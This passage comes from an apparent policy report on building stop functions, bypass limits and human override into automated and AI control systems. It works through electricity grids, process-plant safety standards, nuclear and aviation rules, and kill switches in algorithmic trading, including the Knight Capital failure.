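Some faults develop too quickly for a person to intervene, so VDE wants providers to build in constraints that the system itself cannot override. For example, the device could block System B from cutting off more than two districts in 15 minutes and leave further shedding to the fixed program. This limit could be a hindrance in a real emergency that required faster shedding, so engineers should set it using simulations of severe faults as well as false alarms.

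Controllers can block System B in seconds, but they need longer to take over its work because they have to see which switches it changed, which districts are without power and which lines are close to their limits. If this takes them 15 minutes, the fallback has to protect the network without their help for at least that long, and preferably for 30 minutes.

#### How control returns

Pressing stop does not restore power to a district that is already dark. Controllers should do that as soon as the lines can carry the load, without waiting for engineers to repair System B. The return to automatic control can then follow four steps:

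1. Engineers find the cause and correct it.
2. System B reads the actual position of every switch again, because controllers have changed the network since the stop.
3. System B runs without control of the switches through at least one evening peak, while controllers compare its proposals with their own decisions.
4. The shift manager and an engineer both approve the return, one part of the network at a time.

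One person can stop System B, but restarting it requires two, because a hasty restart may repeat the original fault. The system should also never restart by itself after a power cut or software update.

ISO/IEC suggests that a system that fails to reach its intended state can return to its original state and try again. This works for a failed restart, because the system returns to the fallback state. It would be dangerous for a failed stop, because System B would return to the automatic mode the controller was trying to leave. If the first block fails, the separate device should cut System B's command link altogether.

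### Human control under South Korean and US law

Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act's "high-impact" areas include energy supply and drinking water. The list ends with a general category that the government can extend by presidential decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

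Article 34 of the Korean act requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes this as a duty to have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. The duty falls on businesses that provide such AI, or products or services that use it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). A distributor that delivers electricity with the help of System B might be covered, though it could argue that it only uses AI internally.

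The implementing rules appear to go further. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that operators must define when and how people can intervene, install "interruption and rollback mechanisms" and name a responsible manager. Rollback resembles the power to reverse in Article 14 of the EU act. In System B, rollback could restore the earlier switch positions, but the controller would first have to check that the lines could still carry the load. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that a government agency published practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the act took effect. Some law firms' summaries may describe earlier drafts, so an operator should check them against those guidelines and the final decree.

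In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for the US federal government's own use of AI. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight for such AI and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. A federal agency that runs a dam may have to meet these requirements, but the memorandum does not bind private electricity companies.

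State law could fill that gap, and Montana's nearly did. Its Right to Compute Act, as introduced, would have required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disable an AI system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that legislators removed this duty before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. The Montana Legislature (2025) also dropped requirements to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and to conduct yearly tests of a plan for running the facility without AI.

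The enacted version, Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that the operator develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST or "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) has the same wording, including the misprint. The last page of the enrolled bill still shows the words "shutdown capabilities" from the old title beside their replacement, so a text search can wrongly suggest that the act requires such capabilities.

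Even the duty to have a policy may not cover every system. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". MultiState notes that the act does not define this term. System B's decision to cut off a district seems consequential in the ordinary sense. System C may not be covered because the act excludes database, networking, web-hosting and similar technologies.

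The act also makes new requirements harder to impose. If state and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computing resources infringe rights to property and free expression, they must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. A rule requiring a stop function at a power plant might pass this test, since protecting the public from a serious outage is a strong reason, but the government would have to defend the rule's details. MultiState describes Arizona's narrower 2025 law as preventing local governments from restricting individuals' use of computing power at home, so it has little effect on infrastructure operators.

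Supporters of Montana's approach argue that AI regulation burdens business. A shutdown duty can also do harm if an operator follows it mechanically and switches off a system the network depends on. The introduced bill addressed this danger by combining the shutdown duty with a tested fallback and a duty to consider disruption. A Montana distributor that wants the same protection can write those dropped requirements into its contract with System B's provider, but it should replace "a reasonable amount of time" with a number of seconds.

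## When safety rules limit human override in plants, grids and transport

Any controller on duty at the hypothetical distributor may stop System B, the program that sheds load when a line approaches overload, but should not be free to switch off the relays that back it up. A relay is a protection function, a safeguard that acts without waiting for a person, and safety engineers restrict who may override one, for how long and on what conditions. Industrial plants, electricity grids, nuclear power stations and airlines all had such rules before the EU AI Act, partly because people had sometimes overridden automatic systems that were working correctly.

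### What nine cybersecurity agencies ask of operators

Operational technology is the computing that controls pumps, valves, switches and other physical equipment. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published joint guidance on putting AI into it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and does not change existing law. Its version history lists only the first edition, dated 3 December.

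The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning protection against physical harm from equipment. Buying an AI system does not move that responsibility to the supplier. Before something goes wrong, the operator should agree with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any outside contractor on who does what.

CISA's advice on where a person must decide depends on what the AI can do. If a tool only recommends maintenance, staff can put its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. CISA is more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators know of it. Operators should limit such control unless a human is in the loop. If the AI changes the control logic itself, they should add points at which a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold or a second sensor, for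 example. An AI program at a waterworks might adjust pressure freely within a set band but need an operator's consent to go outside it. CISA also advises that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

The agencies do not call for human approval of every action. Their examples of AI in local controllers include load balancing and keeping equipment in a known safe state, tasks that often leave no time for approval. The summary by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine agencies, calls for a human in the loop only in "critical decisions". Neither the guidance nor the summary includes a way to tell which critical decisions are slow enough for a person to make.

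The agencies say that every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and that the operator should set the performance thresholds that trigger the switch. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so the purchase contract should specify when the operator can turn those features off.

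A manual fallback also depends on staff who can still work manually. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. If the distributor's controllers have not rearranged the network by hand for three years, they may be unable to carry out the manual fallback procedure.

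### Why plants protect safeguards from their own staff

The agencies note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure must already meet. The general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry, such as refineries and chemical plants. In Britain, *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, from the workplace safety regulator HSE, treats the British edition of IEC 61511 as relevant good practice. The reasoning in both standards also applies to an electricity distributor's switching program, though neither was written for one.

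In a typical protection function in a chemical plant, a sensor measures the level in a tank, a controller called a logic solver compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the inflow when the level is too high. Engineers keep these parts independent enough of the ordinary control system that one fault does not disable both. They also assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10 demands at SIL 1 and less than once in 100 at SIL 2.

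The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), since replaced, treats starting a shutdown very differently from blocking one. It requires a manual means of triggering the shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works even if the logic solver has failed. After a shutdown, the process must stay in its safe state until someone resets it. The plant's safety specification can depart from either rule, but must do so explicitly.

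By contrast, an operator needs a key or password to block a shutdown. Designers must minimise the need for such a bypass while the plant is running, and the bypass must not disable the alarms or the manual shutdown. A person can therefore move the plant towards its safe state at any time but needs permission to stop the safeguard from doing so. Blocking a shutdown is more restricted because a needless shutdown usually loses production, whereas a blocked one may kill people.

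Operators have reasons to distrust safeguards. If nine in ten high-level alarms on a tank come from a faulty sensor, an operator who blocks the shutdown each time will be right nine times and flood the site on the tenth. Being right repeatedly also makes the operator more likely to block the shutdown that is needed. The better remedy is to repair the sensor. IEC therefore requires plants to set a maximum rate of false shutdowns in the design and to monitor their causes afterwards.

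The 2003 edition also contains an early restriction on AI. If a plant chooses certain programmable logic solvers for a SIL 2 function because of their good record elsewhere, an assessor must confirm that the system does not use "artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". The clause is narrow, but it probably reflects a general concern that a good record is poor evidence about a system whose behaviour may change.

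### The conditions for a bypass

Staff sometimes have to bypass a safeguard in order to start a plant, test a sensor or replace a valve. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky*, quotes the second edition's rules on this. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software, so the paper's case against old-fashioned key switches deserves some caution, but the quoted clauses don't depend on it. Together with the first edition and common practice, they lead to four conditions:

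- Someone with authority approves the bypass after an analysis of the hazard.
- The bypass has a maximum duration.
- Other measures reduce the risk adequately in the meantime.
- The control room can see that the bypass is active, and the plant keeps a record of who applied it, when and why.

Bypasses have a time limit because engineers assume a maximum repair time when they calculate how reliable a safety function is, and a longer bypass invalidates the calculation. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives this explanation in a company podcast. He has worked on the US committee for these standards since 1994. He traces the common figure of 72 hours to a device that fails on Friday evening and isn't repaired until Monday's day shift.

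Suppose a shutdown function fails on 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. If staff bypass it for 72 hours a year without a substitute, it is unavailable for 0.8% of the year. The bypass alone raises its average chance of failing when needed to about 1.3%, so the plant now has only SIL 1 protection.

The best compensating measure is a second device that does the same job. If there isn't one, Kenexis recommends naming a person to replace the device and specifying which measurement they watch, the value at which they act and what they do. Operators then have to check whether anyone could act in time. A worker with a radio can replace a tank's level sensor if the tank takes 40 minutes to overflow after the alarm. If it takes 90 seconds, operators should stop filling the tank until the sensor is back in service.

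Engineers can also defeat a safeguard from a keyboard by "forcing" a value, so that the logic solver uses a fixed input, such as a half-full tank, whatever the sensor reads. IEC bars forcing from operating procedures and permits it in maintenance only under access controls and a written procedure. An auditor who inspects the key switches should also ask who can log in to the engineering workstation, including any software account.

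### Machines for seconds, operators for minutes on the grid

North American grid rules divide authority between human operators and automatic systems according to how quickly a response is needed. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 hertz (Hz). If it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. Automatic load shedding prevents this by cutting off some customers before the generators disconnect.

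*Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from the reliability body NERC that is mandatory for the companies it covers, requires planners to design a scheme that keeps frequency within set curves in simulations where generation falls up to 25% short of demand. The companies that own the relays must provide automatic tripping as the scheme specifies, and nobody approves individual disconnections. SERC, the regional body for much of the south-eastern United States, requires relays in its region to wait at least six cycles, or a tenth of a second, before they trip.

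People control the scheme before and after it acts. Planners must test the design by simulation at least every five years, and they must assess how well it worked within a year of certain serious events. If it falls short, they need a plan to correct it. The companies that have to carry out the shedding can comment on a scheme before it is final, and the planners must answer in writing.

For slower problems, operators have wide authority and a duty to use it. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires transmission operators to act to keep the grid reliable, either directly or by giving instructions, so an operator who watches an emergency develop and does nothing breaks the rules. Generators and distributors must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements, in which case they must report that they cannot comply.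 Operators must also ensure that the grid's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, relied on that authority on 15 February 2021, when cold weather shut down many power plants. It ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 a.m., according to S&P Global (2021). According to Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021), ERCOT ordered another 3,000 megawatts of cuts when frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, but these helped for only seconds before frequency sank to 59.302 Hz. At 1:55 a.m. it ordered 3,500 megawatts more, and two minutes later frequency had recovered to about 59.7 Hz.

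Frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected, risking a statewide blackout, so the operators had 4 minutes and 37 seconds to spare. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021), from the US federal energy regulator, calls the event the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history, at 20,000 megawatts in total. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and some of them died. But the operators were able to prevent the collapse because they had minutes to act and already knew that supply was short.

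Spain's operators had far less time on 28 April 2025. Excessive voltage made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher still. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first large loss of generation at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but operators switched them by hand, and about 42% of their capacity was not connected. According to Power Magazine, operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when voltage was too low, and had no time to reconnect them.

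Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but it could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. The scheme's designers had set its response in advance for a different fault. ENTSO-E now recommends updating such plans to deal with fast changes in voltage.

People still had a part to play. The first significant voltage swings came at about 10:30, two hours before the blackout, and Bialek (2026), in a lecture at Cambridge, stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420, which left little room before generators disconnected. The time operators have to decide depends partly on how the system is designed, and a lower limit or faster automatic voltage control would have given them more.

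### Thirty minutes without help in a nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for nuclear plants, SSR-2/1, call for automatic safety actions that make operator action unnecessary for a justified period after an accident begins. Many designers, particularly in Europe, use 30 minutes. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies roughly the same figure and expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop faster.

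The 30 minutes are an assumption in the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. An operator who recognises a leak after five minutes may respond at once, but the designer may not count on that response when showing that the fuel will stay cool. The margin allows for the time operators need to work out which of many possible faults they face, while alarms sound and some instruments may be wrong.

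The International Atomic Energy Agency calls for protection systems to prevent operator actions that would defeat them, without obstructing correct ones. Operators took such an action during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Emergency cooling water started automatically, but they reduced the flow because a misleading level reading suggested that the system held too much water. Part of the reactor core melted.

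In the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, the automatic control was wrong. Neither case justifies a general preference for people or machines. In both, a person or an automatic system acted on a false measurement, which is a reason to give the safeguard and the operator independent measurements before deciding which should prevail.

### When a cockpit warning outranks the controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two airliners are about to come dangerously close, their systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each instruction is called a resolution advisory.

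On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system issued an advisory to climb, while the cargo aircraft's system issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed their system's advisory, so both aircraft descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

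The German investigators found that the international rules had not made the order of priority clear enough. The International Civil Aviation Organization tightened them in 2003. EU rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

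Speed is one reason for this rule. The other is that the two systems coordinate their advice, so each crew's safety depends on the other crew following it. A controller might well have chosen a workable manoeuvre, but it would not have been coordinated with the other aircraft. The same applies to load shedding across connected grids, where a company that does not shed its share of load leaves the others short of power.

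The rule also keeps a person at the controls. Pilots may refuse an advisory that would fly them into a mountain. The rule only prevents a second person, who is further away and has older information, from countermanding an advisory.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a broader scheme for AI in a 2024 concept paper. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who decides. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the AI can also decide and act under a person's direction or supervision. In cooperation (Level 2A), it carries out tasks allocated in advance to help the person reach their own goal. In collaboration (Level 2B), the person and the AI work towards a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and can adjust the plan together. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human supervision.

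These levels are more informative than "in the loop" because they describe how work and authority are divided. They do not alone determine who prevails when two people and a machine disagree, as happened at Überlingen, so an operator that adopts them still needs a written order of priority for each conflict it can foresee.

### How fast harm, machines and people are

The figures below for nuclear plants and aircraft are common design values, and the grid figures come from the rules and events already described. The collision avoidance times come from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

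| Situation | Time before serious harm | Automatic response | Trained person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shortage on a North American grid | Seconds to about a minute | Relay trips after a delay of 0.1 second or more | Too slow for the single case |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 24 seconds from the first large loss to separation | Load shedding acted, but on the wrong kind of fault | Could not connect the reactors in time |
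| Aircraft on a collision course | 15 to 35 seconds from the advisory | Advisory names the manoeuvre | Pilot expected to start within 5 seconds |
| Texas, 2021 | Nine minutes below 59.4 Hz | Not needed to restore frequency | Restored frequency in 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| Nuclear accident | From seconds to hours | Starts shutdown and cooling | Designers often count on no action for 30 minutes |

The pilot and the nuclear operator are both highly trained, but the pilot's 5 seconds are for carrying out a practised manoeuvre that the machine has already selected, while the nuclear operator's 30 minutes are for finding out what is wrong. A fast response is therefore weak evidence of human judgement, and a supplier that shows staff confirming its system's proposals within five seconds has probably measured how quickly they comply.

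### Deciding the case, or only the settings

From these examples it is possible to derive a rule. A person can decide an individual case only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time for the action to take effect < time until serious harm*

For certain safety functions that work continuously without a backup, IEC requires the total time to detect a fault and respond to be shorter than the time the hazard needs to develop. When the same comparison is applied to people, the total time should reflect a slow but realistic response, such as that of a tired controller who is already dealing with another alarm. If several cases arrive together, their decision times add up.

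Where the left side is larger, people can decide only the settings. They choose beforehand when the system acts, on which measurements, in what order and up to what limit, and they review those choices after it has acted. People still have control, but over a policy rather than individual actions, and this works badly for faults that nobody foresaw, as in Spain.

Passing the test obliges an operator to put a person in charge only if that person can also contribute something, such as information the machine lacks. A controller who sees only System B's own readings adds little except delay.

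The main objection to the rule is that a supplier can exploit it. The supplier can design a program that runs power lines at 98% of their limit, which leaves no time for people to decide, and then cite the lack of time as a reason to exclude them. The operator should therefore ask whether running the lines further below their limit would give people enough time, and what that would cost. For a line that feeds a hospital, running at 80% may be worth the expense.

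### Three answers for System B

The rule applies separately to each of System B's three hazards, so each needs its own answer. All the figures are hypothetical, and several come from the earlier design of System B's stop function.

In the first case, a line fails and overloads its neighbour so badly that a relay will disconnect the neighbour in 20 seconds. In the earlier example, the controller needed 3 minutes and 5 seconds to stop System B. Approving a disconnection would hardly be quicker, so people can decide only the settings in advance.

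In the second, demand rises slowly on a hot afternoon, and a line now at 80% of its limit will reach that limit in four hours. Controllers have ample time to decide which power to reroute and which customers to cut off if necessary. System B can advise them, but there is no good reason to let it choose alone.

In the third case, the broken sensor from the earlier example makes System B cut off one district every four minutes. The controller has 55 seconds to spare before the second district loses power, so if the check takes a minute longer, the controller stops the system five seconds too late. An attentive controller can meet the test, but the distributor also needs the preset limit on disconnections.

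Engineers should choose the settings for the first case as carefully as they would make a live decision. They should fix the order in which districts lose power, the lines that System B may never cut, and the second measurement that must agree before it acts. In light of the Spanish blackout, they should also make System B check voltage so that it doesn't shed load when that would make matters worse. Any change to these settings should follow the steps that IEC requires for a safety system: a description, an analysis of the effect on safety, approval before work starts, and a test afterwards. NERC's five-year interval for reviewing designs is too long for a program that its provider updates every few months, so the distributor should repeat the simulations after each update.

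Stopping System B might count as bypassing a safeguard. If the distributor relies on it to protect its lines, using the stop function required by Article 14 of the AI Act removes that protection, and the four conditions for a bypass ought to apply. The distributor can meet these conditions in advance. It authorises every controller on duty to press stop, the fixed-threshold program and the relays compensate for the lost protection, the on-screen countdown sets the time limit, and the separate blocking device logs the event.

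An even safer design has the relays alone protect the lines and uses System B only to reduce the number of customers who lose power. Controllers can then stop System B freely, but they still need a key and approval to override the relays, and can do so only for a limited time.

When the decision is built into the settings, outsiders may also need to object in advance. A dialysis clinic cannot contest a disconnection that happens within 20 seconds, and restoring its power afterwards may come too late. NERC gives only the companies that carry out the load shedding a chance to comment beforehand. The distributor could go further by telling clinics, water pumping stations and similar customers where they stand in the disconnection order and letting them challenge it before the summer peak.

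## Kill switches in automated trading

A trading program can send over a thousand orders a second, too many for people to approve one at a time. Financial regulators in the EU and the US therefore focus on limits that people set in advance and on ways to stop a program that goes wrong. Their main rules predate the AI Act and apply whether or not a program uses AI.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading, in which a program sets the timing, price, quantity or another parameter of an order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, states that these rules still apply when a trader approves each order, because the program chose the parameters.

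### What the EU kill function stops

Article 12 of the regulation requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise, staff would have to cancel everyone's orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

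Cancelling open orders does not undo completed trades, and the program may send new orders a moment later. Article 14 therefore requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the positions it leaves behind. The shutdown must not create disorderly trading conditions, which is roughly the market equivalent of a safe state. A firm that has bought one share and is about to sell a related one to balance the risk would be exposed to price movements if the algorithm stopped between the two trades. Firms must have a written policy on using the kill function and must review and test their continuity arrangements every year.

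### Limits that act before a person can

Article 15 requires automatic checks on every order before it reaches the market:

- price collars, which block orders outside a set price range;
- maximum values and volumes for an order;
- a maximum number of messages to the venue;
- a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it.

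Checks on individual orders can miss a malfunctioning program. Suppose a program splits an order for 10,000 shares into 100 "child" orders of 100 shares each. If it gets stuck in a loop and sends 100,000 child orders, each is still small enough to pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to compare the running total with the original "parent" order, which would stop the program at 10,000 shares.

ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader that an order is close to a limit, and the trader may override it, preferably by re-entering the order's details. Traders may not override a hard block by themselves or get around it by splitting the order. Article 15 allows a firm to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised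 it.

The weak point is that firms largely set their own limits and can set them too high to block anything. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined these controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had them, but practices often diverged and were "not always robust". ESMA now expects firms to justify their limits with quantitative data and to count how often each is triggered.

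### Who watches, and who can stop the trading

Under Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation, the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must both monitor algorithmic trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The human response must follow "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no deadline in seconds for it. Firms must also test their emergency contact channels so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.

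ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. It also rejects the IT department as the independent monitor, because IT staff lack the powers and procedures to challenge a trader.

Risk and compliance staff must have the authority to challenge traders, and compliance staff must always have either direct access to the kill function or contact with someone who has it. The regulation does not expressly let them stop trading on their own, so a firm could comply even if its compliance officer had to telephone someone else first. The hypothetical distributor's rule for System B, the program that sheds load when a line approaches overload, is stronger because any controller on duty may stop the program alone. If a firm uses an outside supplier's algorithm, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend it without the supplier's consent.

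### Testing before and after launch

A firm must test a new algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its launch. Before launch, the firm also caps the number of instruments, orders and venues to limit the damage from an undetected fault. For each material change to the software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

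Every year, the firm assesses its systems, controls and governance. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This capacity also matters for the stop function, because a runaway program may overload the systems that staff need to stop it.

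### The US market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), applies to brokers with access to an exchange or similar trading system, and to all their orders, whether a person or a program generates them. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over these checks and cannot leave them to a customer, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

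The rule is shorter and more general than the EU regulation. It does not mention a kill switch or set a deadline for alerts. But in its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC found that a broker had also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

That broker was Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

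Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' parent orders into child orders and send them to the market. On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Any order with that flag would now start Power Peg on the eighth server, and the function would not stop when the order was complete.

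On 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails at about 8:01 a.m. that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Had they done so, they could have found the fault before it caused any losses.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account numbered 33, but could not quickly tell where they came from because the account held positions from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. The team did this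 before they knew the cause and without first disconnecting the system, though reversing a recent change is often a sensible response to a fault.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

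#### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The losses probably did not accrue evenly. The failed repair made the problem worse partway through, which suggests that an early stop would have saved even more, although heavy trading just after the opening could have had the opposite effect.

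An automatic block would have limited Knight's loss far more than any person could have. Knight had set a $2 million limit on account 33 but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, and if they also built up evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. If an alert had come after five seconds and staff had taken two minutes to check it, Knight would have lost about $21 million at the average rate. Relying on human monitoring as the first defence is therefore expensive, though it is still necessary for faults that no limit anticipates.

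#### Which controls were missing

The EU regulation did not exist in 2012, but it is a useful checklist for Knight's failure:

| Control | EU regulation | US rule | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before orders leave | Price, value, volume and message limits | Credit and capital thresholds; rejection of erroneous and duplicate orders | Controls before orders reached SMARS, but inadequate ones on what SMARS sent out |
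| Limit on repetition | Throttle that disables the strategy | Rejection of apparent duplicates | No comparison of orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| Monitoring | Real time, by two functions, with alerts within five seconds | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | A screen without automatic alerts, which did not show the limits and lagged when volume was high |
| Stop | Immediate cancellation and orderly shutdown | Not mentioned in the text | No procedure for halting SMARS or disconnecting it |
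| Changes to software | Review beforehand and a record of who approved | Not mentioned in the text | No second check and no written procedure for SMARS |
| Yearly review | Self-assessment, audit and management approval | Review and certification by the chief executive | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |

The kill function alone would not have saved Knight. After it cancelled the open orders, SMARS could still have sent more, and Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought. Staff needed to disconnect SMARS, and someone needed the authority to do so before anyone understood the fault.

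Knight also had some of the right controls, but not everywhere it needed them. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their loss limits. SMARS had a price limit of 9.5%, but this did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response. An auditor can check for the same failing by asking what changed in other systems after the last incident.

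### Supervision in 2025 and 2026, including AI

US brokers still make some of the same mistakes. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the US, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds, exempted some types of order from the controls or relied on suppliers' tools they did not understand. Others raised a limit during the day without approval and had no procedure to ensure it was lowered again. Failure to reverse a temporary increase is easy to miss because the control still exists and passes a simple test. FINRA recommends checking that automatic controls restore the old limit on time.

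In June 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal a rule on how brokers must treat better prices at other venues. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) notes that the proposal includes conforming amendments to the market access rule. These amendments appear to change only references to the repealed provisions, so the duty to block erroneous orders would remain.

In the EU, ESMA's briefing states that algorithmic trading with AI is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Act's human oversight requirements therefore do not apply to it, which leaves oversight to the trading rules. ESMA says firms should consider testing an algorithm again after retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Because compliance staff must have a general understanding of how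 the algorithms work, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable.

A limit on the value of a model's orders works even if the model is too complex for anyone to explain. This is a major advantage of applying the approach used in trading to AI, including AI agents. FINRA suggests that agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

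### What carries over to power and water

Other sectors can copy this method. People set limits in advance instead of approving each action, a separate control blocks anything that exceeds those limits, staff monitor continuously, and a tested kill switch handles problems the other measures don't.

A limit of this kind would suit System A, which disconnects about 300 households a day for suspected meter tampering. Suppose the distributor adds a throttle that disables the system after 350 disconnections in a day. If a faulty update then flags 6,000 homes, 350 lose power before an employee has to investigate. The throttle would not protect the 15 innocent households among the 300 disconnected on a normal day, because the total is below the limit.

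Markets are a favourable case for controls that block automated actions, partly because rejecting an order usually does little harm. The firm may miss a profit, and customers may have to wait or use another broker. By contrast, if a control stops System B from shedding load during a real overload, the line may be damaged unless the fallback takes over.

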